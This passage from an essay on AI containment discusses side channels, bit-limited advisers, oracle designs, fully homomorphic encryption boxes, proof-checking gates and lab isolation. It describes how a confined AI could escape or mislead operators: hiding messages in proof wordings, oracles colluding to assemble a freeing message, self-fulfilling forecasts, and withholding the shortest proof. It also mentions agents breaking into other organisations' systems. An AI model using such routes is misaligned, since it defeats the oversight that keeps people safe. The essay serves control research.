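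Voltage margins also protect only the correctness of the bits, and a chip that computes every bit correctly can still leak them by radio. Ruling this out would require a second chain of models, from the currents in the chip to the fields outside the case, with an upper bound for the worst program at every link. Engineers measure emissions from the programs they test and add a margin, but this doesn't prove a bound for all programs. A bound on total emitted power would cover every program, but it would probably require extreme shielding, given the figure of 235 decibels for a 1-kilowatt machine.

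The last link, between the design and the manufactured object, may be the hardest to establish. In *A realistic view of formal verification*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Brendan describes the field's grand challenge as arguing from accepted scientific theory that digital designs behave correctly, and identifies this link as a subtler threat. Dickson makes the same point about machines that come with proofs, since the buyer has no simple way to tell whether the machine they received is the one in the proof. A one-gate hardware trojan is enough to make the two differ.

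Tegmark and Omohundro propose factories with provable protection, and chips designed so that available sensors are guaranteed to detect any alteration above a certain size. Both are still research problems. A simple chip with large features would be the natural place to start, since an inspector could use a microscope to compare every wire with the design without destroying the chip.

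## How useful a contained system can be

A system that sends nothing out is safe but useless, so even a perfect container needs one output channel. The system's output can influence the people or machines that act on it. A message of k bits can select any one of 2ᵏ actions, so each extra bit doubles the number of outcomes the system could cause, good or bad. An operator therefore wants outputs that give a lot of help in very few bits.

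### Choosing among twenty designs

Suppose engineers have twenty designs for a pump and can build only one. A contained AI system has studied all twenty and may answer only yes or no. The engineers number the designs and ask whether the best one is among the first ten. They then split the remaining group roughly in half and ask again, until one design is left. Identifying one of twenty designs takes log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, so five answers are always enough.

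The first few bits raise the quality of the chosen design the most. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of twenty designs is on average 1.9 standard deviations better than a random pick. The best of a thousand takes ten bits to name and is 3.2 standard deviations better, and the best of a million takes twenty bits and is 4.9 better.

A hostile adviser can use the same five answers to name the worst design. But the harm has a limit that does not depend on the adviser. Let p be the chance of disaster if the engineers act on random answers. Since p is the average over all 2ᵏ possible messages, the chance of disaster after the worst message is at most

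2ᵏ × p.

One yes-or-no answer can therefore at most double the risk of deciding by coin toss, and five answers can multiply it by at most 32. If the engineers have made sure that all twenty designs are safe, p is zero and no answer can cause a disaster. A thousand-word report takes up about 48,000 bits, so the limit guarantees nothing about it unless p is exactly zero.

The number k has to cover every outcome that the engineers can tell apart. A yes-or-no adviser that may also stay silent has three possible answers. If it may reply in any second of a ten-minute window, a single yes or no can carry log₂ 1,200 bits, or about ten. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), the AI researcher Paul Christiano prevents the adviser from using timing this way with a filter that accepts answers only during the first ten minutes and always reports after exactly ten.

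An adviser that can only choose from a list of twenty designs helps only people who have already written down good options. Without such a list, a few bits of advice may be of little use. In Rinberg and colleagues' ten-bit experiments, the weaker model had to generate its own questions, and the strong model's answers added almost nothing.

### Oracles

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways of controlling an *oracle*, a system that only answers questions, and found considerable difficulties even with this narrow design. If the confinement works, the system can affect the world only through its answers. This rules out any use that requires the system to act on its own, but it does not limit what the answers may contain.

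In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) tried to provide that limit under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it values escape above everything else, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *low-bandwidth oracle* may choose only from a list of answers that people have already judged safe. Simple hardware can enforce this restriction regardless of the oracle's goals. For questions that need free-form answers, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones, but give no method for making the estimate.

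Safe answers can also combine into a dangerous one. Suppose an operator trusts messages of up to five bits and has a question with 1,024 possible answers. Asking two oracles for five bits each would give the ten bits needed, but the operator has not established that ten-bit messages are safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow splitting the question this way only if the operator can check the first half and reward the first oracle before asking the second. Otherwise, both oracles could gain by completing a message that frees them.

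A further weakness is that an oracle can make its own answer come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with 26 fictional companies whose profits depend partly on what the oracle forecasts. A company that would earn 6 without a forecast earns 70% of that plus 60% of whatever the oracle announces. If the oracle announces 6, the company earns 7.8. An oracle that wants to be right would announce 10.5, because

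0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

Their *counterfactual oracle* has no reason to do this. Usually it shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, an *erasure* occurs: nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the answer, and S is a score such as −(F − o)². On average, this score is highest when o equals the expected value of F. Since only erasures count, the oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

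Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way, and its error on unread forecasts fell to zero. When the public saw a forecast, the company earned 30% more than the network had predicted, and further training did not remove this error. Such an error is welcome in a warning, because people who ask about future risks want predictions that prove false because somebody acted on them, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out. The paper also describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so people can read every real answer.

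The counterfactual oracle can answer only questions whose answers an automatic system can score. Doctors who ask whether a treatment works must be ready to test it whenever an erasure occurs. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might then predict what would happen if people had read the second one's answer.

The list of permitted answers works against any system, but the erasure method works only if the oracle maximises exactly this reward, cares about nothing that happens after its shutdown and cannot tamper with the scoring. Containment is supposed to hold without such assumptions about the AI's behaviour.

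### Running an AI system under encryption

An oracle in a metal case can still signal through heat, radio waves and its power supply. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), Christiano proposed making those signals unreadable by encrypting the computation itself with *fully homomorphic encryption*. This method lets a computer without the secret key calculate with encrypted data and produce an encrypted result (Gentry, *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, 2010).

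A toy version shows how this is possible. Let the secret key be 101. To encrypt a bit, add a small random even number and a random multiple of 101. One encryption of 1 is

1 + 6 + 7 × 101 = 714,

and another is

1 + 4 + 5 × 101 = 510.

To decrypt a number, divide it by 101 and check whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0). The product of the two numbers is 364,140, which leaves a remainder of 35, so it decrypts to 1. This is the correct result for "1 and 1", and whoever did the multiplication did not need the key. But the two original numbers had remainders of 7 and 5, and each multiplication makes the remainder larger. Multiplying by 510 again would bring it to 175, which is more than 101, so the remainder after dividing would be 74, and the result would wrongly decrypt to 0. Practical schemes use far larger numbers and regularly refresh the encrypted data with a slow procedure called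 *bootstrapping*.

Christiano's box works as follows.

1. The operator encrypts the AI system and all the data it will need, and keeps the secret key far away from the machine.
2. The machine runs the encrypted system for a fixed time.
3. It then runs an encrypted test of whether the output meets a specification.
4. The holder of the key decrypts one bit, which shows whether the output passed.
5. If it passed, the key holder decrypts the output. If not, nobody ever sees it.

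Without the key, nobody can distinguish this run from an encrypted run of a harmless program, because doing so would break the encryption. The machine's heat, radio waves and timing depend only on encrypted numbers, so they reveal nothing that an outsider can read. For the sealed computer with one wire, encrypting the run would replace most of the physical conditions with one mathematical assumption and one well-guarded key. The machine that uses the key still needs physical protection, and Christiano warns that it could leak the key by radio. The assumption is that certain problems about lattices are hard, and Anthropic's quantum attack in November 2026 targeted this area of mathematics.

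Christiano originally wanted the encrypted system to design a second AI that an automatic test could certify as friendly. Commenters doubted that anyone could write such a test. Christiano agreed that it was probably incredibly difficult, but the box works with any automatic test. The box also prevents the operator from watching what the system does, so monitoring can't serve as a second line of defence.

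The main drawback of running a model on encrypted data is that it is slow. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, took 94.5 seconds to process an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. One H100 needs roughly ten milliseconds for the same work without encryption, so encryption makes it about 10,000 times slower on one chip. Speeds are improving quickly. Two months earlier, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) reported about 366 seconds for a prompt of this length on one H100, which was already 4.5 times faster than an older method.

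Writing an answer takes much longer than reading a prompt. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) kept the whole process encrypted, including the choice of each new token. They used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about one sixty-fifth as many weights as Llama-3-8B. On one H100, the prompt took 4,630 seconds and each further token took 544. At that rate, a 300-word answer would take about two and a half days. Optimisation cut the number of bootstraps per token from 11,751 to 1,072, but they still took up nearly three-quarters of the time for each token.

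*Cachemir* (2026) reports a time of only 1.61 minutes per token for Llama-3-8B, but its tokens come from outside the encrypted computation. A box that worked this way would have to decrypt something at every token, which would reopen the channel that the encryption closed.

These systems exist to hide customers' prompts from a cloud company, so they leave the weights unencrypted. Outsiders cannot tell what the model is computing, but anyone who controls the machine can copy the model. Encrypting the weights as well, as Christiano's box requires, would make the computation even slower.

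*FHE can't save us* puts the slowdown at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times and concludes that encrypted containment is unlikely to arrive in time to matter. The recent measurements fit that range. The essay's estimate that the computation required doubles with every further step in a chain of calculations is wrong for systems that use bootstrapping. In Kanpak and Unat's formula, the number of bootstraps grows in proportion to the number of layers in the model. Llama-3-8B has been run under encryption, which would have been impossible with its 32 layers if the computation doubled at each step.

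The essay's case against encrypted training is stronger. Even if better hardware cut the slowdown to a factor of ten, a laboratory would need ten times as much computing power to train the same model. According to the essay, whoever holds the key would also have dangerous power over a very capable system. Splitting the key and the computation among several parties would reduce this danger but, by the essay's estimate, would make the process about 100 times slower again. For now, encryption suits only short computations by small models.

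### Releasing only checked proofs

Any container that filters an AI system's output needs a test that a machine can apply reliably, and mathematics offers the best one. People write a statement, the system writes a proof, and a gate releases the proof only if a checker accepts every step.

In 2010, Christiano used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, as an example of what one might ask a dangerous AI to prove. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for machine-checked mathematics. According to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Alpöge believes no human could check a printed version.

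The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they first exported it to an inert form, because Lean source files could contain malicious code. They then ran several independent checkers, two of which are formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood the argument.

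Nobody therefore had to trust Claude, or even follow its reasoning, to know that the result on the Riemann hypothesis was correct. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* also presented solutions to ten open problems, with AI-generated arguments formalised in Lean. Very valuable results can evidently pass through a gate of this kind. However, these systems were not sealed. Alpöge and Claude worked together for months, and a contained system that could send out only finished proofs might not have got as far.

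A valid proof can also carry a hidden message, since the same theorem has many proofs. Suppose a system writes a 17-million-line proof and can choose between two equally good wordings in one line out of every hundred. Those choices can encode 170,000 bits, enough for about 3,500 words of ordinary text. A program that filters the output could delete comments and standardise names, but it could not easily remove the choice between different arguments.

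Christiano's remedy was to ask for the shortest proof, one bit at a time. The operator asks a series of fresh AI systems whether they can supply a proof of length 1, then 2, and so on until one succeeds. The operator then asks for a proof of that length to find out whether one begins with 0 or 1, and does the same for each later bit. A filter checks each proof and reports only yes or no. If every system tries its best, the answers spell out the first of the shortest proofs in alphabetical order, so no system has chosen it. To motivate the systems, the operator rewards each success and punishes each failure. Commenters objected that the systems could all hold back the shortest proof, so that the answers would spell out a longer one containing a message. The systems would have reason to do this if they valued escape more than they feared punishment. Christiano then added a note that the scheme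 "doesn't work at all".

It is safer to keep the proof inside and release only the checker's verdict. Mathematicians would learn from a single bit that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not why. A "yes" would be as reliable as the checker, but a "no" might only mean that the system had withheld a proof it could have produced.

The gate also depends on the formal statement matching the intended claim. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), published before the certification, pointed out that having Lean files does not show that they prove the intended claim. For the Riemann hypothesis, the certifiers could compare the theorem with a statement already in Mathlib. A company that wants proof that its new payment software is secure has no such standard statement and must write its own.

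Checkers can also be attacked. In a 2025 Lean community discussion, one member recalled that when somebody proposed a system for trading verified proofs, others immediately thought of many ways to cheat it. Running several checkers on an inert export, as the certifiers did in November, protects against much of this. An operator should also run the checkers on a machine that can do nothing else.

Most tasks have no automatic checker. A machine can confirm that a timetable has no clashes or that two numbers multiply to a third, but it cannot confirm that a diagnosis is correct or that a business plan will succeed. A new drug needs a trial, which exposes patients to risk before anyone knows whether it works. When no machine can judge the output, people have to read it, and no hardware can stop the system from affecting the outside world through them.

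### Connected products and isolated laboratories

Many people get considerable value from AI systems that only answer questions. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) reports that nearly 1.3 million people a week discussed advanced science and mathematics with ChatGPT in January 2026. Weekly messages on these topics grew by about 47% during 2025, to nearly 8.4 million. A model behind a cap on outgoing data could serve much of this demand, because the answers are mostly text.

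Agents are useful because they can act. A coding agent downloads software, changes files and runs programs, and a purchasing agent spends money. Without access to networks, files or accounts, they could only give advice. For an agent, losing these abilities matters more than the slowdown from isolation, which is sometimes small. Confidential computing, for example, slows most language models by a few per cent.

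After the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, Semafor argued that confinement is irrelevant because most commercial AI is connected to the internet. It added that models with downloadable weights are now nearly as capable as the leading ones, and that anyone can easily remove their safeguards against hacking. *FHE can't save us* observes that the laboratories best able to build strong containment also have the strongest financial reasons not to.

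For connected products, this argument is largely right. No one can seal a system whose customers pay for its access to the outside world. An operator can still limit particular effects. For example, a purchasing agent given a prepaid card with $200 on it cannot spend more than that through that card, whatever it decides to buy. It could do harm in other ways, such as by sending a fraudulent message.

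But the argument does not cover systems that don't serve customers. Tests of dangerous capabilities are the clearest case, because their main result is very small. OpenAI's hacking test had 898 tasks, so the number solved fits in ten bits, and a list of which ones were solved fits in 898 bits. Researchers studying how the model solved them can read the full records inside the facility. The test doesn't need an internet connection, and it would be especially unwise to give one to a model with reduced safeguards.

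Stored weights are even easier to isolate. Nobody is running the model, so a backup on an encrypted disk in a vault is just as useful without a network connection. The backup is still worth protecting when other models are publicly available, because the weights most worth stealing belong to models stronger than any the public can download.

Internal research falls between these cases. Researchers need to see results and share code, but they can do most of this inside an isolated network, and often only a small amount of data has to leave it. Isolation is a bigger obstacle when a laboratory wants to train one model at several sites, because the SL5 standard forbids the direct network links that such training needs. It also slows researchers who are used to downloading any software they like. These restrictions are still easier to accept than they would be for a commercial service, because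 the laboratory can decide in advance which few things have to leave.
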